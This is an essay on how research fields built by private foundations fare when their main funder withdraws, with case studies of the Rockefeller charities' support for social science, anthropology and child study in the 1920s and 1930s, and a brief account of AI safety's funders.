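# What happens to patron-built fields when their main funder withdraws

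## How a foundation builds a field, and the ways it can leave

Private foundations paid for much of the early growth of several research fields, including American social science in the 1920s, the study of foreign regions after the Second World War and, more recently, the study of dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. These fields are *patron-built*, meaning that one or two private funders paid for most of their posts, training, meetings and organisations in their early years. One of these funders is the field's *main funder* if it gives more than the field's other sources could replace from what they already give. A *withdrawal* is any end to, or large cut in, the main funder's support.

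Few people have studied withdrawals systematically. For *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues interviewed 47 people, most of them foundation staff, about 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation. They describe it as the first empirical study of how funders leave that area. For *Foundation Exits* (2019), Behrens and Gordillo surveyed both funders and grantees, but only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the questionnaires. Neither study follows a whole research field after its funder has left, so most of the evidence has to come from the histories of particular fields.

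### The parts of a field

*Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020), a report by Bridgespan, a firm that advises nonprofits and foundations, defines a field as a set of people and organisations working on a common social problem, and expressly excludes academic subjects. Patron-built fields include both kinds, with some based in universities and others mostly in think tanks and campaign groups. In practice they have four parts: paid posts, a way of training newcomers, journals and societies through which members judge one another's work, and people outside the field who want its results.

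Academic posts matter most, because a field without its own must rely on other departments to employ its members. In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, Jacobs calls a subject a "discipline" only if many colleges have a department for it that offers its own degrees. Sociology meets this definition, with 1,039 American institutions offering a bachelor's degree in it in 2009, but demography does not. Demography has a scholarly association, respected journals and regular meetings, but no departments of its own and only a handful of doctoral programmes, so young demographers look for work in sociology, economics or public health, or at the Census Bureau. When a demographer in a sociology department retires, the department doesn't have to hire another. The sociologist Stephen Turner, whose account Jacobs builds on, thought interdisciplinary efforts so often fail because they lack a protected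 job market.

Even a department does not secure a field permanently. Jacobs points out that many colleges no longer have a separate physics department because too few students majored in physics. A field still needs enough students and continued funding from deans.

A field replaces the people it loses by training new ones. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Luke Muehlhauser interviews the Brown University sociologist about a theory he published with Neil Gross in 2005. Frickel and Gross proposed that a new intellectual movement is more likely to succeed when it has access to research money and jobs, and when its members have places to spend sustained time with possible recruits. They based these propositions on case studies, which Frickel warned are not designed to yield general knowledge.

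Journals and societies are easier to establish than doctoral programmes and departments. When Jacobs wrote, translational medicine, which tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments, already had new journals, an international society and a $370 million research complex at the University of Pennsylvania, but no doctoral programme or department in the country. A field can therefore look complete to a visitor at its annual conference and still have little to sustain it.

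Outside demand is the part of a field that a funder can do least to create. Governments may want trained staff, or firms may want a technique. If only the funder wants the results, others have little reason to pay for them.

### What foundations buy and what they leave to others

Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, compared eight cases, including bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics and the conservative legal movement. He concluded that funding the obvious things often works, which for a young academic field means workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. Eight short histories are not enough to establish how often the same approach fails. American environmentalism and animal advocacy, also among the cases, grew mostly on money from many small donors, so patronage is only one way to build a field.

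Foundation money is attractive because it can support work that government money supports poorly. URA (2026), an American association of research universities, describes philanthropy as particularly valuable for early, interdisciplinary and risky research that is hard to sustain through federal programmes. In the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020), Eric Isaacs, president of the Carnegie Institution for Science, compared philanthropy to venture capital because foundations can back work outside the mainstream and change direction quickly. Those quick changes are a risk for a field that already depends on a foundation's money.

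The early history of area studies, the joint study of a single region's languages, history, politics and society, shows the order in which foundations usually fund a new field. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation first paid for teaching, textbooks and dictionaries in languages that few Americans studied. In 1944 it brought scholars together with officers of the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation, to discuss what should follow the war. From 1946 it paid universities to open centres, beginning with Columbia's Russian Institute, and by 1954 it had spent over $8 million. It worked with the strongest existing university centres, and it could count on the government to employ the graduates because the government was short of analysts and diplomats.

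Foundations usually leave permanent commitments to others. Jerome Greene, an early secretary of the Rockefeller Foundation, advised its trustees to avoid gifts in perpetuity and to help only communities that had the will and the resources to meet the need themselves. On that principle, a foundation pays to start a centre or a professorship, and the university later takes on the salary and the ordinary teaching. The state pays for large-scale research and hires many of the people the field trains. The Rockefeller Foundation gives a similar account of its own work in public health, saying that it ran a campaign against hookworm in the American South, then worked with governments to build public health systems in other countries. The foundation is describing its own success, but most builders of fields hope for this kind of handover.

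### Five kinds of withdrawal

Le Cornu and colleagues sort exits into three types, mainly by what drives them. "Embedded" exits are part of a grant's design, often from the start. "Organic" exits arise along the way, for instance when a board changes its priorities. "Forced" exits come from events outside the foundation's direct control. A finer division by cause is more useful for research fields, because the cause affects who might become the *successor funder*, meaning one that pays for a substantial part of what the departing funder paid for. For example, the possible successors after a change of priorities differ from those after the reason for funding is lost.

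A foundation may merge into another fund, as the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial did in 1929. The money is still available, but new officers decide where it goes. A merger takes time to arrange, so grantees can usually anticipate it, although they may not learn until afterwards which programmes the new officers will keep.

More often the foundation continues but changes its priorities, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it left nuclear security. The foundations that Behrens and Gordillo surveyed most often attributed their exits to changes in their finances, leadership or priorities. Le Cornu and colleagues also heard of other causes, including donor fatigue and a programme officer's personal interests. Grantees may get almost no warning or several years' notice. The MacArthur Foundation's guidance allows for a final "legacy" phase, typically of two to five years, to secure a programme's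 achievements. Less orderly funders can leave grantees uncertain. One interviewee told Le Cornu and colleagues about a charity director who was growing desperate because a major funder kept answering "maybe".

Planned closure usually gives the longest warning, often many years. In a *spend-down*, a foundation decides to give away its whole endowment by a set date and close, as the Whitaker Foundation did in biomedical engineering and the John M. Olin Foundation did in law and economics. Behrens and Gordillo cite an estimate that about 19 per cent of American family foundations created between 2010 and 2014 intended to spend down, compared with 3 per cent of those created before 1970. Long notice helps only if somebody acts on it, and some of the funders whom Le Cornu and colleagues interviewed had given little thought to managing the scheduled end of a grant, because they did not regard it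 as an exit.

Sometimes a funder leaves because the reason for funding has disappeared, or seems to have, as happened in Soviet studies when the Cold War ended. The event is public and may be sudden, but the cuts tend to come later, as each funder draws its own conclusion. This kind of withdrawal is especially hard on a field because possible successors have the same reason to leave as the main funder. If a foundation merely loses interest, the case for the work remains and may persuade another funder.

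Some funders collapse with little or no warning, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. Le Cornu and colleagues found that everyone with direct experience of a forced exit remembered it as painful. One described a trustee's death, after which the foundation dismantled the programme with "just no process". A bankruptcy can be worse than a death, because the estate may demand that recipients return money already paid (a *clawback*).

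A withdrawal can also be partial. The funder may stop making large new grants, or leave one part of a field and stay in another. To soften its departure, it may make a *terminal grant*, a final and usually large payment meant to support the grantee after the funder leaves, or a *tapering grant*, which shrinks in steps to zero. The funders in the ocean study commonly recommended giving ample notice and reducing funding gradually, but nobody in the study tested whether grantees did better as a result.

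Nonprofits also remember exits differently from foundations. Nine of 14 foundations told Behrens and Gordillo that they had helped grantees build capacity as they left, but only one of 18 nonprofits recalled such help. The samples are tiny and the two groups may not have dealt with each other, but the gap is wide enough to treat a foundation's account of its own exit with caution. In *When Shift Happens*, Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), who work at foundations, accept that a badly handled exit may leave a field worse off than the funder found it.

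### How to tell whether a field survived

Five measures cover most of what people mean by survival:

- *Money* is the field's total yearly spending, after inflation.
- *Posts* are the paid positions reserved for its work, with permanent ones counted apart from those that end with a grant.
- *People* are the researchers still working on its questions, whoever employs them.
- *Output* is what they produce, such as papers, books, graduates and advice that a government uses.
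- *Survival of the name* means that departments, journals or societies still carry the field's label.

These measures often give different results, partly because they change at different speeds. Funding can stop in a day, but a tenured professor may stay for thirty years after the grant that created the chair, and papers from old grants keep appearing long after the last payment. A publication count taken two years after a withdrawal will probably look healthy whatever has happened to the field.

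They also disagree because people and ideas can leave an organisation and carry on elsewhere. Researchers follow money, though the sociologist Raymond Mack, whom Jacobs quotes, found it "somewhat embarrassing" to say so. Those who came for the funding may leave when it ends and take their methods into a neighbouring subject where nobody uses the old name. The ideas of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies, have fared better than its departments. Conversely, American studies has kept its name since the 1950s, but on Jacobs's account its theories and methods changed markedly in every decade.

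None of the five measures shows what caused a change. Muehlhauser distinguishes growth that comes from deliberate work inside a field from growth that comes from outside events, such as a shift in geopolitics, and the same distinction is needed for decline. Students may lose interest in a field before its funder leaves, for example, and that may explain both the funder's departure and the field's later decline. Bridgespan (2026) argues that rigorous measurement of field-building is feasible, and describes an evaluation of early mathematics education that first examined what had changed in the field between 2011 and 2023, and only then what one foundation's money had contributed. The same order would suit a study of a funder's withdrawal.

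### The arithmetic of replacement

A foundation's influence on a field comes from its share of the field's budget, which can be large even when foundations provide little of higher education's total revenue. In *How a few foundations shape academic culture*, Tan (2026) estimates that American foundations give roughly $1.2 billion a year to the humanities, arts and social sciences, equal to 0.16 per cent of American higher education's revenue. But he argues that this money has disproportionate influence in fields with few other sources of funding.

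Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, of which one funder gives $60 million and the others give $40 million. If the main funder leaves, the others must give $100 million to keep total spending the same, an increase of 150 per cent. In general, if the main funder's share is *s*, the others must raise their giving by *s* / (1 − *s*) times its current amount, which climbs steeply as *s* grows.

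| Main funder's share of spending | Rise needed from all the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

A taper spreads the same burden over time. If the $60 million falls to zero in five equal yearly steps, the other funders have to raise their giving by $12 million each year, an increase of 30 per cent in the first year and an average of about 20 per cent a year over the five. A terminal grant of $120 million would fund two more years at the old level. An endowment of the same size, paying out 4 per cent a year, would yield $4.8 million annually, 8 per cent of what the field had lost. Replacing the whole $60 million this way would take $1.5 billion, which helps explain why only one of the 14 departing foundations in Behrens and Gordillo's survey had created an endowment.

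This calculation assumes that the other funders stay. If $10 million of their $40 million comes from donors who relied on the main funder's judgement and leave with it, the remaining funders must increase their giving from $30 million to $100 million, a rise of 233 per cent. But the field may not need the full $100 million if part of it paid for buildings or courses that now exist. A single organisation can also be harmed by losing a funder that provides only a small share of its income. Most of the nonprofits that Behrens and Gordillo surveyed did not regard any one foundation's money as critical, but nearly 80 per cent said that an exit had harmed their work.

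### AI safety and its funders

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially systems capable enough that their makers might lose control of them. It includes technical work on making systems pursue their developers' aims, tests for dangerous abilities, and research on law and policy. Much of its early money and many of its early recruits came through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money and careers will do the most good. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, became the field's main funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A second large source, the FTX Future Fund, was financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made grants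 for less than a year before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Some of the people who built AI safety had studied how others built fields. Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, and wrote his comparison of eight fields at Open Philanthropy.

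## The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial's merger in 1929 and the social sciences

The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial was the main American funder of social science in the 1920s. John D. Rockefeller founded it in October 1918 in memory of his wife, and at first it gave mostly to churches and welfare organisations such as the Salvation Army and the YMCA. He started it with an endowment of over $13 million and added roughly $60 million in January 1921, according to *The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial* (2014), a chapter of David Seim's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Modern Social Science*. The Rockefeller Archive Center puts his total gifts at about $74 million. The Memorial merged into the Rockefeller Foundation in January 1929, after only about six years of large grants to social scientists.

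### What Ruml built

Beardsley Ruml, a psychologist in his twenties, became the Memorial's director in 1922. In a memorandum that autumn, he argued that people working in social welfare lacked reliable knowledge of how individuals and groups behave, and that universities were not producing it. As Craver recounts in *Patronage and the Directions of Research in Economics*, he thought academic social scientists had too much teaching and too little help collecting and tabulating data, so they wrote speculative work from second-hand evidence. He still preferred universities to separate research institutes, because universities were stable and brought together a wide range of professional opinion.

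Ruml's main tool was the block grant. The Memorial gave an institution a sum for three to five years, and the institution decided how to divide it among projects. The money could pay for clerks, statistical assistants, equipment, books and time away from teaching. The trustees insisted that the recipient make the formal request and choose the research problems and staff. They were cautious because the Rockefeller Foundation had suffered political attacks over a study of industrial relations that it commissioned after strikers were killed at a Rockefeller mine in 1914. But Ruml took an active role, travelling widely and urging leading academics to plan broad programmes of research.

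In the chapter *Research Centres*, Seim identifies five university centres that grew with the Memorial's support between 1923 and 1929. The University of Chicago studied the city, the London School of Economics (LSE) concentrated on economics, and North Carolina concentrated on race relations. Columbia worked on the connections between law, politics and other fields, and Harvard worked on industrial psychology. The LSE appealed to Ruml because its founders wanted economics to advance by collecting facts. Cambridge was more eminent in economics but got nothing for the subject after an adviser reported in 1924 that its economists were "not at all anxious to grow".

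The Memorial also supported two national bodies. The Social Science Research Council, which the Chicago political scientist Charles Merriam and others formed in 1923, brought together members from seven scholarly associations to plan research across their subjects and award fellowships. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an independent institute in New York that the Memorial had supported since 1922, measured national income and studied business cycles, the recurring swings between boom and slump.

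By the end of 1928 the Memorial had appropriated about $40 million, over half of it for social science. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Chicago received $3.4 million, the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, $2.8 million, and the Research Council $2.7 million. Columbia received $1.4 million, the LSE $1.25 million and Harvard $1.2 million. Most of these universities already had professors of economics, politics or sociology, and the Memorial mainly paid for their research. At the LSE, it also helped to hire full-time teachers, put up buildings and enlarge a tiny endowment.

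### The merger, from 1927 to 1929

In 1927 Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer and Rockefeller trustee who had helped choose Ruml, began to reorganise the family's charities. He wanted to bring all their research into the Rockefeller Foundation. Some trustees also complained about Ruml's autonomy and free spending, so the merger was partly a way to control how the Memorial gave money. Nobody proposed to abandon the social sciences.

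The Memorial's officers prepared for the merger by reviewing their own work. In November 1927 the trustees adopted eleven principles that Ruml had spent five years developing. Seim sets these out in *Preparing for the Merger with the Rockefeller Foundation*, and they included support for both pure and applied research, fellowships for individuals, an international programme, and a ban on any direct influence over findings. In May 1928 a committee recommended that the Memorial cease to exist as a separate body, and its legal existence ended on 3 January 1929.

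The Foundation's new Division of Social Sciences took over the Memorial's programme and its current grants. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1929* lists available balances at consolidation of $12.1 million from the Memorial and $7.4 million from the old Foundation. A separate $10 million went to the Spelman Fund, a new body that worked mainly on public administration. Ruml resigned, and Edmund Day, a Harvard-trained economist and statistician, became director of the new division. Sydnor Walker, who had run the Memorial's grants for social work, stayed on.

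### Giving before and after the merger

Grantees gained a new patron in 1929 without losing much money. If the Memorial spent a little over $20 million on social science in the six years from 1923 to 1928, it gave at least $3.3 million a year. Craver reports that the Foundation appropriated nearly $18 million for social science between 1929 and 1934, or about $3 million a year. Annual funding fell slightly in dollars, but American consumer prices dropped by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so the money probably bought as much as before.

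The number of new fellows also rose, from 62 in 1928 to 68 in 1929 and 98 in 1931, across two programmes, one run by the Rockefeller charities themselves and the other by the Research Council. In its first year the new division also made long commitments of its own, including $850,000 over ten years for an institute of international studies in Geneva and $150,000 over five years for Harvard's economists. It increased the Memorial's support for a fifteen-volume encyclopaedia of the social sciences.

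Support for the National Bureau rose. The Foundation gave it a new five-year grant in 1929 to equip its statistical laboratory and hire research assistants. Payments to the Bureau were $37,500 in 1929 and about $84,000 in 1934. These two figures alone are weak evidence of an increase, because the first is exactly half of the $75,000 the Foundation set aside for the Bureau's general budget in 1934 and may cover only half a year. But the Rockefeller Archive Center reports over $5 million in support for the Bureau in the two decades after the 1920s, roughly $250,000 a year, and describes the Foundation's support as more substantial than the Memorial's.

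The merger therefore fits the broad definition of a withdrawal only in the formal sense that the main funder closed. The real cut came later, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1934* lists only $1.16 million in social science appropriations, about a third of the average for the previous five years. That single-year total may be misleading, because many grants ran for several years and a separate emergency fund was also paying for economic studies in 1934. Jones-Kern (2008), of Bowling Green State University, puts the two charities' giving to social science at nearly $55 million from 1918 to 1940. By a rough calculation, that leaves at most about $2.8 million a year for 1935 to 1940, so giving seems to have recovered somewhat from the 1934 low, though for different purposes.

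### When the Foundation narrowed its programme

Accounts disagree about when the Rockefeller Foundation narrowed its social science funding. In its historical timeline, the Foundation says it chose international relations, economic stabilisation and public administration as its three major fields a year after the merger. Jones-Kern dates the change to about 1933, four years after the merger. The annual reports resolve the disagreement because they distinguish the fields the Foundation favoured from the work it stopped funding.

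Day began to favour particular fields almost at once. He doubted the value of Ruml's interdisciplinary approach and preferred grants for defined projects. By 1930 over a third of social science appropriations went to studies of economic stabilisation and the damage that slumps do to workers. But the Foundation also continued the general programme of block grants it had inherited from the Memorial. As late as 1934 it appropriated more for institutional centres (about $314,000) than for its three special fields (about $236,000).

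The trustees decided in 1934 to end the general programme "as soon as practicable". The new programme began in 1935 and, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1935*, covered social security, international relations and public administration. "Social security" had a broader meaning than it later did in the United States. It included research on changes in the economy, which the Foundation had previously called economic stabilisation, as well as protection against unemployment, sickness and poverty in old age. The programme still covered the same three fields in 1939.

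The early date is right for the Foundation's choice of favoured fields, and 1934 to 1935 is right for its withdrawal from everything else. But by 1933 it had already given tapering grants to several schools of social work and was leaving anthropology. Universities that relied on block grants had notice from 1934 or 1935 that the Foundation intended to stop paying for their general research by 1940.

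### How the final grants worked

In 1935 the Foundation made final grants totaling $549,000 to seven institutions. Each grant tapered over several years, and none ran beyond 1940. The grants were small compared with the earlier support, as the table shows. The table's earlier figures are the yearly sums available for general research around 1934, some of which the institution had to match from other sources.

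| Institution | Earlier yearly grant | Final grant, 1935 | Years of earlier support |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | $75,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 |
| Harvard University | $75,000 | $150,000 | 2.0 |
| University of North Carolina | $30,000 | $75,000 | 2.5 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $30,000 | $75,000 | 2.5 |
| London School of Economics | $17,000 | $45,000 | 2.6 |
| American University of Beirut | $16,000 | $45,000 | 2.8 |
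| Rumanian Institute of Social Sciences | $7,500 | $9,000 | 1.2 |

Over four years, Chicago's $150,000 would average $37,500 a year, half its earlier annual grant. The LSE did worse than the table suggests, because it had also been receiving $30,000 a year for research facilities and postgraduate teaching. Its final grant was slightly less than one year of the two earlier grants combined.

The Foundation expected universities to take over the cost. Its officers had long worried about dependence and often required a university to match their money. John Van Sickle, who ran social science in the Paris office, later recalled that part of his job was to stop local supporters from cutting their own giving by as much as the Foundation gave. In 1934 the Foundation extended its support for the University of Virginia's social science institute by five years, in tapering amounts, so that the university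 could find permanent funding. The grant was $30,000, about three times the institute's yearly support. A year later the Foundation justified its exit by saying that universities now recognised the importance of this research and were taking responsibility for it. This was the departing funder's own view, and in 1935 nobody could yet know whether the universities would keep paying.

The Rockefeller Foundation had already had trouble withdrawing from schools of social work. It gave them tapering grants, hoping that their universities would stabilise the budgets, but the Depression brought the schools more students and more work while leaving the universities short of money. At Chicago, a $50,000 annual grant for the School of Social Service Administration lapsed in 1934, as did an offer of endowment that the university had been unable to match. Enrolment had meanwhile more than doubled. Nobody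 else could pay more as the Foundation's grants shrank, so it had to return. It renewed the endowment offer on easier terms and added two grants, $50,000 over four years without conditions and $125,000 over five years that the university had to match.

### The Depression and the new patron's priorities

The Depression left the Foundation with much less to give. Its income fell 42 per cent, from $14.1 million in 1929 to $8.2 million in 1934, and its total payments fell by a third, from $19.0 million to $12.7 million. Some cuts were likely whatever the officers thought of social science. A 1934 report, written mainly by Fosdick, recommended replacing institutional grants with project grants. Craver describes the report as a response to the endowment's financial crisis.

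A shortage of money does not explain which grantees lost their funding, however. The Foundation began 1935 with about $5 million uncommitted. That year, while it was winding down its grants to Chicago and Harvard, the trustees agreed to keep funding the Brookings Institution at $75,000 a year. Brookings had been one of the Memorial's largest grantees, and its research suited the three new fields. The Foundation also paid it about $90,000 that year for studies of urgent economic problems. The Foundation could still afford a generous exit, too. In 1935 it gave a $1 million endowment to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which belonged to a natural science programme it was closing. That was nearly twice the value of the seven final grants in social science.

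Some of the change in priorities came before the crash. The trustees were complaining about Ruml's spending by 1927 or 1928, and Day preferred narrower projects when he took over. The block grants would therefore probably have shrunk eventually even in good times, though perhaps less and more slowly.

Still, the two causes are hard to separate completely, because the Depression changed what the Foundation wanted to know. In September 1931 Day told the trustees that no problem of his generation more clearly needed a solution than economic stabilisation. In April 1933 the trustees set aside $1.5 million for urgent work on the Depression, which brought extra money to some grantees, including the Research Council and Brookings. It seems most likely that the Depression reduced total funding and pushed the Foundation towards practical economic questions, while the new officers and trustees decided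 that most of the cuts should fall on general university research.

In Germany, politics was a separate cause of the funder's withdrawal. The Foundation had given an institute for the world economy in Kiel $30,000 over three years and later a $16,000 emergency grant. In the spring of 1933, local Nazis forced out two of the institute's leading economists, both Jewish, and its director resigned in July. The Foundation then refused further general support, although its Paris office continued to make small grants for individual projects.

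Fosdick became the Foundation's president in July 1936 and was openly skeptical of social science. He saw no results comparable to those of the Foundation's yellow fever research, and he believed Ruml and Day had promised too much, particularly about forecasting the business cycle. Ruml replied years later that a third of the money given to universities for social science would always be stolen and a third wasted, but that the last third would do a lot of good if the funder were patient. Van Sickle lost his post, and Day left in 1937 to become president of Cornell. By 1940 the institutional grants and the European fellowships had ended, and by 1942 none of Day's original team remained.

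### What became of the main grantees

All four of the Memorial's best-known grantees survived the 1930s, and all four exist today. Their experiences in between were rather different.

Chicago kept the most durable things the Memorial had bought. Its Social Science Research Building, which cost the Memorial $1.1 million, opened in November 1929 and brought seven departments together. In 1934 the Foundation gave the university $100,000 to fill gaps in its collection of public documents, and the Foundation also had $500,000 available to endow the social sciences there. But Chicago lost flexible money for new research. The university continued to employ its professors, so this loss did not threaten the departments' existence.

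The LSE also kept its buildings and library, but the Foundation's payments were unsteady. They totaled about $36,000 in 1929, $99,000 in 1934 and $22,000 in 1935 for development, research and buildings. The 1934 figure included building costs, so research money fell less than the totals suggest. After the final grant, British economists could turn to the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, which the Foundation and a small group of other funders set up in 1937. The Institute did its own studies and passed money to university researchers, so the Foundation continued to support British economics after it ended general support for the LSE.

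The Research Council had no university to fall back on and depended heavily on Rockefeller money, so it survived by doing more of what the Foundation wanted. Rockefeller payments for its general budget and research programmes fell from about $215,000 in 1929 to $111,000 in 1934, but the Foundation also paid about $128,000 in 1934 for special committees and emergency studies, which brought the total, excluding fellowships, slightly above the 1929 level. One of these committees examined federal statistics and persuaded the government to create a Central Statistical Board, and several of the committee's members and staff moved into government work. After 1935 the Foundation gave the Council $225,000 for a committee on social security, which trained researchers and helped federal officials run the new welfare programmes. Fellowships suffered more, with new appointments falling from 30 in 1932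 to 13 in 1934.

The National Bureau did best, because its work on income, prices and unemployment fitted Ruml's programme, Day's and the one that followed. In 1939 it received $940,000 for research and cooperative programmes, according to *1939 rockefeller foundation* (2013), a summary of the year on a history blog. The size of that grant seems to conflict with Craver's conclusion that social science had lost favour at the Foundation, but she writes mainly about Europe. The Bureau also had an ally in Joseph Willits, its executive director, who took charge of the Foundation's social science division in 1939. Willits believed in large institutional commitments, although Fosdick did not.

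The Foundation finally ended its support for the Bureau in 1952 with a $2 million grant, which the Rockefeller Archive Center calls a "terminal capital grant". If the Bureau had invested it all and spent 4 per cent a year, it would have had $80,000 annually, less than a third of the Foundation's average support over the previous two decades. By then the Bureau had received Rockefeller money for thirty years, and other foundations, most notably Ford, were taking over as the main private funders of social science.

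## Anthropology, child study and public administration after the Memorial

Three smaller fields that the Rockefeller charities had also funded had very different prospects after the merger. The Rockefeller Foundation dropped anthropology within about four years. Child study, which combined research on how children develop with advice to their parents, passed from one Rockefeller body to another until about 1940. Public administration, the study of how to run government offices, had the Spelman Fund and its $10 million. All three fields went through the Depression and depended on the same family of charities, so the differences between them probably have more to do with the fields than with the times.

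### Anthropology loses its fieldwork money

Anthropology received only $2.2 million, or 4 per cent, of the nearly $55 million that the Memorial and the Foundation gave to social science between 1918 and 1940. The $2.2 million, which Jones-Kern takes from the Foundation's records, includes money for archaeology and several hundred thousand dollars for projects that were not strictly anthropology or were of doubtful scientific value. The trustees never made anthropology a "field of concentration", though they did so for economics and international relations. Jones-Kern suggests that they saw less practical use in anthropology.

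These modest grants still expanded anthropology at several universities. Chicago used more than $100,000 to turn a minor anthropology department into a leading one. Harvard received a similar sum in the early 1930s and became the only American university able to support large numbers of graduate students in physical anthropology, the study of human bodies and their variation. Rockefeller money also paid to establish Australia's first university anthropology department, at Sydney.

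The Sydney department began in December 1923 with a request from the Galton Society, a New York group that promoted racial anthropology and eugenics, for $50,000 to measure and test Aboriginal Australians. The same historian, writing as Kern (2013), describes in *From Biological Determinism to Cultural Relativism* how the society then lost control of the project. The Foundation's officers liked the plan but insisted that Australians run it. The first choice to head the department, an anatomist, died of typhoid, and a second anatomist declined. The Australians then chose A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, who studied social customs, and the Foundation's office replied that it knew of nobody by that name who had won distinction in anthropology.

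In May 1926 the Foundation nevertheless committed up to $20,000 a year for five years. Radcliffe-Brown found 40 students waiting for him in Sydney. Within about ten years, grant recipients had published more than 170 books and articles. Many were minor, but the best helped discredit the racial theories that the Galton Society had hoped to advance. By the time the Foundation left, Sydney had a department with its own aims, and a journal, *Oceania*, that published the fieldwork.

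From 1933 or 1934, the Foundation's revised social science programme explicitly excluded anthropology. The Foundation made no new grants in the field but gave some existing recipients extensions that tapered over a fixed term, and all payments had stopped by 1940. In a later article, Kern dates the end of funding to the mid-1930s, which fits the decision better than the last payment. The final report on the Australian grants, dated July 1938, covers twelve years of funding, so the Australians apparently had four or five years to prepare for its end.

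Young anthropologists who had not yet done their fieldwork were the most likely to have suffered. Rockefeller fellowships and grants had sent Raymond Firth to the Pacific island of Tikopia and Reo Fortune to Dobu, off New Guinea, and no university salary covered such expeditions. Jones-Kern records no department closing or professor losing a chair. He doesn't try to count the expeditions that never took place, so the size of the loss is unknown.

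The students trained before the cut kept the field going after it. Harvard's graduates headed most of the graduate departments of physical anthropology that opened after the Second World War, and they took Harvard's curriculum with them. Jones-Kern also points out that scholars had cited the Rockefeller-funded work from the South Pacific 457 times since 1990. Those citations are evidence that the early research was useful, but they have little bearing on how anthropologists managed after the Foundation left.

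New patrons appeared within a few years. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which began in 1941 as the Viking Fund, made anthropology its main concern. After the war, the Rockefeller Foundation again supported anthropology indirectly, through area studies programmes that included it, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The American military and other federal agencies also paid anthropologists to become experts on regions of strategic interest, according to a textbook chapter, *Anthropology in the American Century 1945-1975*. The purpose of the funding had changed, since the government wanted knowledge of particular regions and had no special interest in anthropology as a discipline.

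### Lawrence Frank's child-study institutes

In the spring of 1923 the Memorial's trustees wanted a better way to spend about $1 million a year on children than giving lump sums to groups such as the Scouts. Ruml asked Lawrence K. Frank, an economist who had worked for the New York Telephone Company, for ideas. Frank proposed that universities study young children scientifically and that mothers meet in small groups to learn from the results. The Memorial would pay for research institutes, fellowships, and organisations to run the mothers' groups.

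The first new institute opened at Teachers College, Columbia University, in late 1924. The Memorial soon gave comparable support to the Iowa Child Welfare Research Station, founded in 1917, and to new institutes at Minnesota, Toronto and the University of California at Berkeley. Each centre received about $100,000 a year. Elicker and Barbour credit Frank with influencing at least nine such institutes between 1917 and 1930, but he joined the Memorial only in 1923, so he cannot have helped found Iowa's.

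Some universities took the money without much enthusiasm for the subject. Berkeley's leaders showed little interest until Frank opened negotiations with Stanford, their neighbour and rival. At Minnesota, established departments questioned whether research on children had any intellectual value and wanted the money for themselves. Harvard refused the offer. A sceptic in 1927 might reasonably have expected most of these institutes to close as soon as the grants stopped.

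After the merger, more than one organisation supported child study. According to Empire ADC's archive catalogue, *Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial records, 1916-1949*, the Spelman Fund took over some of the grants for child study and parent education. Frank ran the Rockefeller programme in child development until 1933, when he moved to the General Education Board, an older Rockefeller charity for schools and colleges. He left in 1936 for the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, where he later took part in the meetings that launched cybernetics.

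The Board was mainly interested in older children. In 1933 it set aside $10 million for the education of adolescents, because the Depression had left many of them without work and schools had to find ways of keeping them. By the time the programme ended in 1941, the Board had appropriated almost $9 million, some of it for research on adolescent development but little for nursery schools or the study of infants. John D. Rockefeller Jr. also had a smaller Davison Fund, which was concerned with child welfare and ran from 1930 to 1942, according to the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2014). Child study therefore had about twelve years of declining or redirected Rockefeller support after the merger, considerably more than anthropology had, and Frank was there to argue for it for the first seven.

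Most of the institutes lasted. The committee list in the National Society for the Study of Education's *Intelligence* (1940) shows staff at Iowa, Minnesota and Berkeley. Iowa's director was also dean of the graduate college, and Berkeley's was a professor of psychology, so both had secure university positions. At Minnesota, Dale Harris became an instructor in the institute in 1939 and a full professor by 1948, according to a curriculum vitae held by SRCD. The institute's secretary, Kathryn Bellows, stayed from 1926 to 1968. The university had probably taken over at least part of the payroll, since careers this long are otherwise hard to explain. Toronto's Institute of Child Study also survived and is still part of the University of Toronto.

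The institute at Teachers College probably did worst. It had a troubled administrative history from the start and never quite fulfilled its promise. Leta Hollingworth, the Teachers College member of the 1940 committee, is listed only as a professor of education, but this is weak evidence that the institute had closed, since she might not have belonged to it.

Parent education, the other half of Frank's plan, faded much more than the research did. The Child Study Association of America, which led the movement, received $40,000 a year from the Memorial starting in 1924 and further Rockefeller money until the mid-1930s. By the early 1930s, the association had decided to stop expanding and concentrate on New York. Historians later had to rediscover the movement, although one of its conferences in the 1920s had drawn several thousand women to the Waldorf-Astoria hotel.

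The Memorial had tried to give this work an income of its own. It secretly paid for Teachers College, Yale, Minnesota and Iowa to hold a majority of the shares in the new *Parents' Magazine*, and intended the dividends to fund research on children. The magazine became the best-selling educational periodical in the world, but the universities didn't know whether they could legally sell their shares, and the publisher, George Hecht, gradually took control. The universities got a financial return only decades later, after Frank, long retired from Rockefeller service, threatened to sue. The scheme might have replaced part of the lost grants if the universities had actually controlled the company.

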